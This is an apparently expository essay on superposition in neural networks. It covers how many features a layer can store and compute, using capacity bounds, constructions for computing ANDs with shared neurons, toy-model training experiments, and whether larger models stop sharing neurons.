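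Scherlis and colleagues argue that a network should give extra capacity to whichever feature lets it reduce the loss most. If each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the last, it is often best to give several features a fraction of a dimension each. If each increase helps more than the last, every feature should get a full dimension or nothing.

They worked this out exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The answer depends on each feature's importance *v* and on its kurtosis *κ*, which measures how much of the feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is usually zero but takes the value +*a* or −*a* with total probability *p*, its kurtosis is 1/*p*.

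- A feature gets its own dimension if *v* is greater than a threshold *λ*.
- It gets nothing if *v* is less than 2*λ*/(*κ* − 1).
- In between, it shares.

The threshold *λ* is set so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. With a density of 10%, features share dimensions if their importance is between 0.22*λ* and *λ*. With a density of 1%, the lower limit falls to 0.02*λ*. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, which in this example means a density of at least one third, no features share dimensions. These thresholds hold for independent features and this particular task, so they should not be applied to a language model. They do show that sparsity can make sharing the best solution rather than an accident of training.

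Capacity measures only how much feature directions overlap. A feature with a capacity of 1/2 might be easy or impossible to recover, depending on what else is active and how the next layer reads it.

### How many directions fit?

When *d* features share a smaller number of dimensions, *n*, the Welch bound limits how small their overlaps can be. For directions of length 1, the largest overlap between any two, ignoring its sign, is at least

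√((*d* − *n*) / (*n*(*d* − 1))).

For three features in a plane, the bound is exactly 1/2, so no arrangement has a smaller worst overlap than the triangle. In wide layers, the unavoidable overlap is tiny. In the 14,336-dimensional space of an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a million directions must include two with an overlap of at least 0.0083, and the bound never exceeds 0.0084 however many more directions we add.

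The Welch bound only gives a minimum, so it doesn't show that so many directions with small overlaps exist. For that, researchers usually cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about compressing sets of points into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short direct argument:

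1. Make each coordinate of each direction either 1/√*n* or −1/√*n*, by tossing a coin. Every direction then has length 1.
2. The overlap of two such directions is the average of *n* random signs, which is usually close to zero. The probability that it exceeds *μ* in size is at most 2*e*^(−*nμ*²/2).
3. There are fewer than *d*²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds *μ* is less than *d*²*e*^(−*nμ*²/2).
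4. If *d* is at most *e*^(*nμ*²/4), this probability is below 1, so at least one outcome of the coin tosses has no overlap greater than *μ*.

With 14,336 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.1, there is room for more than 10¹⁵ directions. Doubling the width squares this number. But if we allow overlaps of only 0.01, the same argument does not guarantee even two directions.

This does not show that the layer can store 10¹⁵ usable features, because the argument concerns two directions at a time, while a layer stores the sum of all the active ones. Suppose the direction of an absent feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of ten active features. Their combined effect on its reading is 1, the same as if the feature were present. Even in the triangle, where the directions are as far apart as possible, having all three features active looks the same as having none active.

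### The width needed to read features back

The number of features a layer can usefully store therefore depends on how many are active at once and how the next step reads them. If the readout were unrestricted, width would not limit the number of features. A single number with unlimited decimal places could record any number of on-off features, one per digit, but a neuron that computes a weighted sum followed by a ReLU could not pick out the fiftieth digit.

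Garg and colleagues consider the simplest kind of readout, one fixed weighted sum for each feature. They require each sum to be within *ε* of the feature's true strength, which lies between −1 and 1, on every input with at most *k* active features. A width proportional to *k*² log *d*/*ε*² is enough. The coin-toss argument shows that a layer this wide has room for directions whose overlaps are all below *ε*/*k*, so *k* active features can disturb any reading by less than *ε*.

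No other choice of directions does much better. Garg and colleagues prove that, at a fixed tolerance, the width must grow at least as fast as (*k*²/log *k*) log(*d*/*k*). This holds even for codes that store a feature along one direction and read it along another. The proof starts from a table of how strongly each feature affects each reading. In a perfect code, this table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A layer with few neurons can only produce tables of low rank, which can't be close to the perfect one. If the layer is too narrow, every large group of features must therefore include a pair that interferes noticeably. With so many interfering pairs, some feature has at least 2*k* others that disturb it, and at least *k* of these push its reading in the same direction. An input with those *k* features makes the reading wrong by more than *ε*.

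Sparse recovery, which engineers developed to reconstruct signals from few measurements, works with a much narrower layer. It searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations. For suitable directions, including random ones, it exactly recovers any combination of *k* out of *d* features with a width of about *k* log(*d*/*k*). But it must solve a new optimisation problem for each input, while a neuron only adds up its inputs and applies a fixed function.

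The *k*² requirement applies when one code must work for every possible combination of *k* features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that with random directions, a width of about *k* log *d* is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability on any one combination. In the worst case, all *k* disturbances push a reading the same way and their total grows in proportion to *k*, but with random directions most of them cancel and the total grows only with the square root of *k*.

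The following table compares the three for a million features. It leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the requirements grow rather than the actual number of neurons needed.

| Active features (*k*) | Linear readout, every combination: *k*² log *d* | Linear readout, one combination: *k* log *d* | Sparse recovery: *k* log(*d*/*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,400 | 140 | 120 |
| 100 | 140,000 | 1,400 | 920 |
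| 1,000 | 14,000,000 | 14,000 | 6,900 |

With the constants included, the two results can be compared for a million features in 14,336 dimensions, with errors of up to one half. That is the largest error that still lets us tell an absent feature from one at full strength. The construction of Garg and colleagues handles every combination of up to 8 active features. Vompa's formula allows 93, with a 99% chance of success for any given combination, if nothing else disturbs the activations. Neither number is an estimate for Llama, because a trained network's directions are not random.

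In the two-feature code, sharing gained nothing with a linear readout. A linear readout works here because we measure success differently. With a million uncorrelated features of equal variance in 14,336 dimensions, it must leave at least 98.6% of their total variance unexplained, yet every reading can be within one half of the true value. Most of the squared error comes from small errors on the many absent features, and a threshold can remove those errors.

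A bias and a ReLU provide such a threshold, but they don't remove the *k*² requirement. If a feature's weighted sum is higher on some input without the feature than on some input with it, no bias can separate the two inputs. Garg and colleagues use this to extend their lower bound to on-off features read by a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU, which is what an ordinary neuron in the next layer computes.

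Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the same readout as Elhage and colleagues, but ask only whether it identifies the right set of on-off features. For each feature, the highest reading when it is absent must be below the lowest reading when it is present, so that a bias can separate them. For directions of length 1, this works for every combination of up to *k* features exactly when each feature's *k* largest positive overlaps and the sizes of its *k* − 1 most negative overlaps add up to less than 1. In the triangle, *k* can be 2. This agrees with the earlier table, where the readout identified the right two features at full strength, although their readings were too weak.

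Requiring a layer to read every combination of features correctly is much stricter than requiring it to read typical ones correctly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features and 25 neurons, in which every pair of directions overlaps by 1/7 or −1/7. By their test, the layer correctly reads every combination of up to three features, since 3/7 + 2/7 is less than 1, but not every combination of four. Yet they show a combination of six that it reads correctly. In general, the number of active features that such a layer can always read correctly grows roughly with √*n*. For randomly chosen features and suitably spread directions, the number it can usually read correctly grows with *n*/log *d*.

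These results allow the number of features to grow exponentially with width only while the number active at once stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature has a fixed density *p*, adding features also increases the number active at once. The number of features a layer can hold is then only proportional to its width. The number per neuron can still be large. Ignoring a constant factor, sparse recovery limits it to roughly 1/(*p* log(1/*p*)), which is about 22 at a density of 1% and 145 at 0.1%.

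### How much of the case against one neuron per feature is proved?

Premise 4 of the capacity argument, that a layer with more features than neurons cannot match them one to one, follows from counting alone. The theorems above prove the part of premise 3 about storage, that a layer can store many more features than it has neurons and recover each one to within a stated error. The proofs assume that features add up along fixed directions, that few are active at once, and that the next step can tolerate the error. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts in language models occupy several dimensions or lie along curves, so the first assumption is only partly true of real models. The second assumption is premise 2, which mathematics can't settle.

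The theorems show that such codes exist, but not that training produces them in a language model. A layer could still assign one neuron to each of its *n* most important features and drop the rest, as the toy networks did when features were dense. So far, the evidence that training makes features share neurons comes from small networks whose features researchers invented. Ordinary training, sparse features and a ReLU were enough to produce sharing in those networks, which is good evidence that it doesn't require anything unusual.

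Storing features is also only a small part of what neurons do. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer can compute only one weighted sum per neuron, so it cannot read every stored feature separately. Its neurons must combine features to compute new ones, which may require more neurons than storing them does.

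## How many different jobs can the same neurons do?

A neuron's task is a computation, so we cannot tell how many tasks a layer's neurons can share just from the number of features it can store. The simplest feature a layer can compute from two others is their AND, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. For example, a network might combine "the text is in French" with "the text is about food" to get "French text about food".

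No weighted sum of two features, even with a constant added, equals their AND. The sum's values for "neither" and "both" always have the same total as its values for "first only" and "second only", but for the AND these totals are 1 and 0. A ReLU neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes the AND, because *a* + *b* − 1 is positive only when both features are present.

This makes computing features harder than storing them. Stored features are added together, but computing an AND requires a nonlinear step, and a layer has only one of those per neuron. Storage also works with almost any random directions, whereas the weights of a layer that computes must specify which new features to produce from which old ones.

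The obvious design gives the AND of each pair of features its own neuron. With 1,000 on-off features there are 499,500 pairs, so this design needs 499,500 neurons. Each neuron has exactly one task, so listing each neuron's task explains the whole layer.

### Sharing neurons between ANDs

*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* (2026) describes a small network that uses six neurons to recognise eight athletes by their first and last names. It should accept "Peyton Manning" and "Babe Ruth" but reject "Peyton Ruth". Each neuron has a bias of −1 and weights of 1 for both names of four athletes, and each athlete has three neurons.

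"Peyton Manning" activates neurons 1, 3 and 5, which gives three votes. "Peyton Ruth" activates only neurons 1 and 3, the two that Manning and Ruth share. No two athletes share all three neurons, so a threshold of 2.5 votes accepts every athlete and rejects every mismatch. A single neuron could not do this, because only four of the 16 name combinations that activate it are athletes. The same design needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

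Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use the same kind of voting to compute the AND of every pair of features:

1. Connect each neuron to each feature with a small probability *p*, using a weight of 1. All other weights are 0.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its activation is then one less than the number of its connected features that are present, or zero if none is.
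3. To read the AND of two features, average the activations of all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and *p* is 5%. Each neuron connects to about 50 features, and so to about 1,225 pairs of features. About 25 neurons connect to both features in any given pair. If only those two features are present, each of these neurons has an activation of 1, so their average is 1. Any other features present can only raise the average.

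| Members of the pair present | Correct value | Expected reading, 3 features present in total | Expected reading, 10 features present in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| one | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| neither | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With three features present, a threshold of one half will almost always give the right answer. With ten, the readings for pairs with one member present are close to one half on average, so many will exceed the threshold. Computing with shared neurons therefore depends on sparsity, just as storage does.

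Each AND in this layer is spread across several neurons. Removing one neuron lowers the readings of its 1,225 pairs from about 1 to about 0.96, still well above the threshold. In the design with one neuron per AND, removing a neuron would delete one AND and leave the rest unchanged.

One could still correctly describe each shared neuron as "active when at least two of these fifty features are present". If that description counted as the neuron's task, the list of tasks would be complete. But the 10,000 descriptions would include none of the 499,500 ANDs that the layer computes, because those depend on how the next layer combines the neurons.

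Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, a layer like this can compute every AND correctly on every permitted input. The width it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features if each feature has its own input, and roughly as the square root of the number of features if they arrive in superposition.

These guarantees concern growth and provide little information about layers of realistic size. The first involves the eighth power of the logarithm, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so the guaranteed saving is only about twentyfold, even ignoring constant factors.

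In the same paper, Hänni and colleagues also show that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no biases already makes all the ANDs readable, which complicates the counting of jobs. To read the AND of two features, one adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. When only one feature is present, the two groups have the same average activation and cancel out. When both are present, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the first group is more active.

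Nobody trained this layer to compute anything, yet it computes ANDs whether or not anything uses them. Being able to read a feature from a layer's activations is therefore weak evidence that computing that feature is one of the layer's jobs.

### A ceiling on jobs per neuron

How far can sharing go? Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first upper limit on it that is lower than exponential. Their argument counts the possible settings of the weights:

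1. The task is to compute an ordered list of *T* different ANDs. A single architecture must be able to compute any such list, with only its weights changing from one list to the next.
2. Merely reordering *T* ANDs gives *T*! different lists, and each needs its own setting of the weights.
3. Weights that take up *B* bits have at most 2^*B* settings. The weights must therefore take up at least log₂(*T*!) bits, which is roughly *T* log₂ *T*.
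4. In a network with a fixed number of layers, each with *n* neurons that read from *n* others, the number of weights is proportional to *n*². If each weight has a fixed number of bits, *T* can be at most proportional to *n*²/log *n*.

The limit holds for any activation function, because the argument does not depend on what the neurons do. It holds even if only two features are present at once, and even if the network is wrong on a fixed share, below one half, of the relevant inputs. Adler and Shavit prove the same limit for networks that must be able to rearrange their features into any specified order.

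When few features are active at once, *n* neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with *n*, but for these families of tasks they can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* of them. Dividing by *n* gives a ceiling of about *n*/log *n* jobs per neuron. The table below shows this ceiling for two realistic widths, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

| Neurons in the layer | Ceiling on jobs | Ceiling on jobs per neuron |
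|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.4 million | 340 |
| 16,384 | 19 million | 1,170 |

Making the layer four times as wide multiplies the ceiling on jobs per neuron by about 3.4, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width and each neuron therefore has more weights to specify its part in different jobs. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of weights is a good guide to how many features a network computes. If so, the number of jobs grows faster than the number of neurons.

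The figures in the table are upper limits, not measurements. A layer with 16,384 neurons might do 19 million jobs, or 16,384, or fewer. The limits are consistent with premise 5 of the capacity argument, that the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons as networks gain capacity, but they are not evidence for it.

Adler and Shavit also show that this limit can nearly be reached. Their network computes any list of *T* ANDs without errors, with a number of neurons proportional to √*T* log *T*. For most features, the network assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both inputs to that set. If both inputs are 1, they add up to 2, and a bias of −1 reduces the activation to 1. Further steps remove the interference between overlapping sets.

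This construction assumes that at most two features are active. Allowing *v* active features multiplies the number of neurons it needs by a factor that includes *v* × 2^*v*, which is 10,240 for ten features. The ceiling may therefore be far from achievable when more features are active. But the ceiling rises to roughly *n*² if the network only has to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order, and is allowed some errors.

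Hänni and colleagues' layer can exceed the ceiling. If *n* neurons are enough for roughly *n*² features in superposition, they compute about *n*⁴/2 ANDs. This doesn't contradict the ceiling, because computing every pair is one fixed task, and specifying it takes no information. The next layer still has to select the ANDs that matter and needs the weights to read them. A language model presumably needs particular combinations, such as those that make up names and facts, which seems closer to Adler and Shavit's arbitrary lists. But their theorem limits an architecture that must be able to learn any list, and one particular task could be much easier.

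### Does training find shared solutions?

People chose the weights in all of these constructions except the random layer. Elhage and colleagues provided early evidence that training can also produce shared computation. According to Shi and colleagues, Elhage's group trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), separate circuits would need two neurons per input. When the inputs were sparse, the network instead shared neurons between them and used some neurons to suppress the interference that others caused.

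Later experiments on a similar task showed that other things can easily be mistaken for shared computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A skip connection also carried the inputs past the neurons to the output, so the full target for each input *x* was *x* + ReLU(*x*).

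The trained network had a lower error than a network that gives each of 50 inputs its own neuron and ignores the other 50. Several neurons contributed to each output, and the network seemed to be doing 100 jobs with 50 neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" to distinguish it from superposition.

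*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to the skip connection. The network represented its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlapped slightly, so the skip connection leaked a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had two tasks, computing the 100 ReLUs and correcting this linear mixing.

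Bhagat and colleagues then varied the amount of mixing. Without mixing, the network no longer beat the simple comparison, whose average error per active input is 0.083 (one sixth for each ignored input and zero for the rest). More mixing gave a larger advantage, up to a point. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. This is good evidence that the lower error did not come from computing 100 ReLUs. However, Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the original network, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs.

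Heimersheim, an author of both papers, also co-wrote a third, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), which removed the skip connection so that the target was exactly the ReLU of each input. On average, two of the 100 inputs were active. With the usual squared error, the network again learned the simple solution, handling half the inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest. Each neuron in that network has one job that no other neuron has, so the matching claim is true of it, even though there are far more useful jobs than neurons.

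Changing the loss to the fourth power of the error changed the solution. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of one half. Under the fourth power, the four smaller errors together add only a quarter as much as the single larger one, so spreading the error over many inputs lowers the loss. With this loss, the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the simple solution. The network spread its errors this way for every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8.

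In the new solution, five to seven neurons handle each input, and each neuron handles 10 to 12 inputs. An input's weights are around 0.34 to its own neurons and slightly negative to the others. The output weights are close to the best linear inverse of these input weights. To test whether the set of neurons identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons. For every pair they could compare, the strongest output became the one for the second input.

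Which neurons are assigned to which inputs hardly matters. A code designed by hand to keep the overlaps small and even, with five neurons per input, had a loss only 12% higher than the trained network's. So there may be no deeper reason why a given neuron is assigned its eleven inputs rather than another eleven, and looking for a common theme among them would be a mistake.

Sharing neurons reduces accuracy here too. Because inputs interfere, the network keeps its outputs low, at about 81% of the correct value when only one input is active. Each neuron takes part in about eleven jobs, but the network does only two jobs per neuron, since its 50 neurons compute 100 functions.

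Together, the three papers suggest that training can produce shared computation, but that whether it does depends on the loss. Toy networks that only had to store features stored them in shared dimensions under ordinary squared error, while this network did not share neurons until the loss changed. Language models train on another loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next token, so neither result applies directly to them.

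Squared error does not always prevent sharing, either. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, using a loss based on squared errors with extra weight on the rarer cases. With three inputs active and 1,000 neurons, the network learned a design in which each neuron responded to every input, whereas neurons in the design of Hänni and colleagues ignore most features. Each input's weight was about 0.1 or about −0.25, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which.

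For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no interference from other inputs, their activations are:

| Inputs present | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
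| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Averaging over many neurons in each group reduces the interference from other inputs. Each neuron belongs to one of the four groups for every pair, so it contributes to all 4,950 ANDs.

Newgas found this design even in networks with 4,950 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own neuron. A shortage of neurons therefore can't fully explain the sharing. The result depends on sparsity. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training began to favour solutions that did not really compute the ANDs, especially in narrow layers.

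Other small networks have learned codes that share neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found overlapping sets of neurons in networks they trained on logical formulas, much like the sets in Adler and Shavit's construction. In *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a network to pick out a few tokens from a large vocabulary, and it gave each token its own combination of shared neurons. Most of its outputs were nearly perfect, but occasionally the chosen tokens together activated all the neurons of another token, which the network then wrongly included. Gibson points out that results from such a small network are not direct evidence about larger ones.

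Training can also find a shortcut that makes the number of jobs look larger than it is. In *Two Handcrafted Models*, a six-neuron network trained on the athletes task used a couple of neurons for voting, but others worked in pairs. Each first name had a score and the matching last name had the opposite score, so a real athlete's total was zero and a mismatch gave some other number. One neuron in each pair detected positive totals and the other detected negative ones.

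Two such neurons can check any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a name. But the neurons compute only whether the names match. Both are inactive for every athlete, so a later layer could not use them to identify the athlete. Counting this as an unlimited number of jobs would therefore be misleading.

So far, there is only indirect evidence that large language models compute with shared neurons. When a network does this over many layers, small errors can build up, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that remove them. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests for signs of such error correction in six models from different families. If a model removes small errors in each feature, a disturbance concentrated on one feature should affect its output more than an equally large one spread over many features.

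The models behaved this way for directions that probably correspond to features, but not for random directions. We would expect this if the models compute in superposition, though something else could also make a model resist small disturbances. The test does not estimate how many jobs each neuron does.

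## Does a larger network stop sharing its neurons?

If the capacity argument is right and networks share neurons because they have too few, a larger network should share less, and one with more neurons than features should not need to share at all. Llama 3.1 405B has 6.7 million MLP neurons, and it isn't obvious that text contains more useful features than that. According to Premise 5, the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons, but the counting limit on computation (about *n*²/log *n* jobs for *n* neurons) only shows that such growth is possible, not that it happens.

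### A network with neurons to spare

The best experimental support for this reply comes from Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They generated data with 512 features. Each feature was active one time in 64, with a random strength between 0 and 1, so about eight were active at once. A fixed random projection compressed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, from which a network with one layer of ReLU neurons had to reconstruct all 512. They could therefore change the number of neurons without changing the number of features or inputs.

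They scored each neuron by presenting each feature alone at full strength and dividing the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations for all 512 features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

One network had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features. Of the 512 features, 503 had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two each, and the last four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Other networks, trained with lower learning rates (smaller adjustments to the weights at each step), ended with far fewer monosemantic neurons but the same loss, so dedicating neurons to single features did not reduce accuracy.

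Where a feature had two neurons, the second did more than duplicate the first. The output of a single ReLU neuron is a line with one bend, which the network uses to filter out weak signals, since these are probably interference from other features. A second neuron adds a second bend, which makes the estimate more accurate when the feature is strong.

Jermyn and colleagues noticed that the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so they tried starting every bias near −1. This leaves every neuron inactive at first, which stalls training, so they let the biases drift slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. For this task, the method produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried. With 256 to 512 neurons, these networks had a slightly higher loss than networks with the usual starting biases, and with more than 512 they had a slightly lower loss.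 Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that networks share neurons to make up for having too few.

The result also held for a task that requires computation. When networks with 2,048 neurons had to output the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic ones had lower loss.

But having spare neurons did not guarantee that each feature got its own. At low learning rates and with ordinary starting biases, networks with the same 1,024 neurons stayed largely polysemantic, much as Newgas's networks shared neurons even when they had one available for every AND. Even the networks that started with negative biases kept 65 polysemantic neurons, about one for each of the 64 inputs. Together, these 65 neurons compute a nearly linear function that raises each output slightly in proportion to the evidence for its feature. A list of features and their dedicated neurons would leave out this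 function, which is spread across many neurons.

Dedicated neurons also depended on sparsity. As the average number of active features approached the number of inputs, more neurons became polysemantic, and at about twice that number almost no monosemantic neurons remained. The extra neurons also required more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by removing connections at random, but the resulting network had a worse loss than a smaller, fully connected one that used the same amount of computation.

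The main limitation for our question is that the number of features stayed at 512 while the number of neurons grew, whereas nobody sets the number of features in real data.

### Do useful features run out?

Language has a long tail of rare things, such as a particular village, a minor character in a novel or an obscure function in a programming library. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If a million features followed the same law, those ranked from 100,001 to 1,000,000 would make up 16% of all occurrences, although each would account for fewer than one occurrence in a million. Those ranked from 10,001 to 100,000 would also make up 16%. Each tenfold increase in the number of features would add about the same share of occurrences, so a larger network could keep using its extra capacity to represent rarer features.

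A larger network could also use its extra capacity to give existing features more room. We can calculate the split between these uses from the small network of Scherlis and colleagues. In their solution, the most important features each get their own dimension, those of middling importance share dimensions, and the network ignores the rest. The table assumes that every feature has a density of 1% and that importance is inversely proportional to rank. It gives approximate results for an infinite list of features and for one that stops after 5,000.

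| Dimensions | Endless tail: own dimension | Endless tail: sharing | 5,000 features: own dimension | 5,000 features: sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 1,200 | 25 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 12,000 | 280 | 4,700 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 49,000 | 2,200 | 2,800 |
| 5,000 | 1,300 | 61,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

If the tail of features is endless, a network of any width represents about 12 features per dimension. Even when a thousand features each have their own dimension, tens of thousands of others still share. If the tail is finite, sharing declines as the network widens, but it disappears only when there are as many dimensions as features.

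This supports the claim that larger networks continue to share, but not premise 5, because the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The calculation assumes that features differ in importance but are all active equally often. If the less important ones are active less often, a layer can store more features per dimension. Suppose a layer stores 100,000 features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, with ten active at once on average. Extending the distribution to a million features raises that average only to about 12. By the width formulas for typical numbers of active features, storing ten times as many features takes about 1.5 times the width with sparse recovery, or 1.7 times with a linear readout that must handle every combination. This is the best theoretical case for premise 5, though it applies to storing features and not to computing them.

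*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) tested whether training uses added width in this way, using the compression network of Elhage and colleagues and 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active at once. Although all the features were equally important and equally frequent, narrow networks represented some and left out the others. Wider networks represented more features, until none were left out. Further width reduced the overlap between features. The number of features per dimension rose until about the point where the network represented all of them, then fell. When some features were more frequent than others, the rarest were the last to be represented as width increased.

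The width a network needs to represent all *d* features grows roughly as *k* log(*d*/*k*), where *k* is the average number of features active at once. In this example, that is a few hundred dimensions, ignoring a constant factor. A network can therefore represent every feature long before it has a dimension for each one. Between those two widths, features share dimensions less as the network grows, but they still share them. These dimensions are not neurons because they have no nonlinear function, but Jermyn and colleagues' networks also needed more neurons than features before dedicated neurons became an advantage.

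### More weights for each neuron

Larger models tend to have more neurons and more weights in each neuron. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 405B has four times as many weights as one in Llama 3.1 8B, because the token vectors it reads and writes are four times as long.

This follows from the usual way of enlarging a transformer. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, calculate that width and depth should grow in proportion, and find that several families of models stay close to the best ratio of width to depth. The number of weights then grows as the cube of the width, but the number of neurons grows only as its square. A model with a thousand times as many weights has about a hundred times as many neurons, each with ten times as many weights. If the number of features grew in proportion to the number of weights, the number of features per neuron would grow too.

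We can estimate how much each neuron could store by multiplying its number of weights by the number of bits each weight can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
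|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 458,752 | 6,709,248 |
| Weights per neuron | 12,288 | 49,152 |
| Bits per neuron, at 2 per weight | about 25,000 | about 98,000 |
| Bits per neuron, at 3.6 per weight | about 44,000 | about 177,000 |

Suppose a job consists of combining two features out of a million to produce a third. Identifying the three features takes about 60 bits. At 2 bits per weight, a neuron's weights could specify about 400 such jobs in the smaller model and 1,600 in the larger one.

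These numbers depend on three assumptions. The first is that the estimates from much smaller models, trained largely on synthetic data, apply to Llama. The second is that information is spread evenly over the weights, including those of the attention steps. The third and most doubtful is that a job takes the same number of bits in both models. A neuron that reads a single feature from a token's vector may need all its input weights to pick out that feature's direction accurately. In a model four times as wide, the direction has four times as many coordinates. If the number of bits a job takes grows in proportion, the larger neuron can do no more jobs than the smaller one. The extra weights could therefore let each neuron do more jobs or do each job more precisely.

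### Two explanations of why larger models do better

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. As models grow, their loss falls smoothly, roughly following a power law. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. Two explanations of it have opposite implications for premise 5.

According to Liu and Gore, the mainstream explanation for why larger models do better is that the data themselves contain power laws. Some features, skills or tasks are much more common than others, and models learn the common ones first. Larger models also learn more of the rare ones, so on this view the number of features grows with the model.

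In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed the other explanation. A model that already represents all the relevant features along overlapping directions can improve by reducing the interference between them. If the model's width is *m*, the squared overlap of two typical directions is about 1/*m*. The squared error from interference is proportional to this overlap, so doubling the width should halve that part of the loss. If the model instead leaves out the rare features, the loss is the sum of their frequencies, and how it falls with width depends on how common those features are.

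They compared this prediction with openly available language models. The part of the loss that depends on width was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power of 0.91 ± 0.04; the predicted power was 1. To connect this with superposition, they treated tokens as the features and examined the output head, the table of weights that turns a model's final vector into a score for each possible next token.

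A rough calculation shows why this result favours interference over missing tokens as the explanation for the loss due to width. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and it represents only the most frequent tokens, one per dimension. Widening it from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions would reduce the share of text made up of missing tokens from 28% to 17%, a drop of 40%. For the same widening, the interference theory predicts that the loss due to width would fall by 75%, and the fitted power gives 72%.

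But this evidence about neurons is indirect, because the output head has no nonlinear function for each dimension and therefore no neurons to share. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements support an interpretation of the output head but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and Gore later fitted loss curves with separate terms for training time, width and depth. They found the width term less conclusive for Pythia, whose models span a limited range of sizes, than for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. In their theory, width accounts for only a third of the avoidable loss when a fixed amount of computation is used in the best way. Even if interference explains that third, larger models could also be learning new features.

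The output head also has fewer features per dimension in larger models. Llama 3 models of all sizes use the same vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which is 31 tokens per dimension in the 8B model and 8 in the 405B model. If the features inside the network were as limited in number as the tokens, premise 5 would be false. But designers fix a model's vocabulary before training, and nothing comparable fixes how many names, facts and combinations its MLP layers can represent.

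### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Even if a network had enough neurons for every feature, some neurons might remain polysemantic by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Because a network starts with random weights, one neuron will happen to respond slightly more to dogs than the others do, and training may strengthen that response until it alone represents dogs. If the same neuron also happens to respond most to aeroplanes, it can end up representing both.

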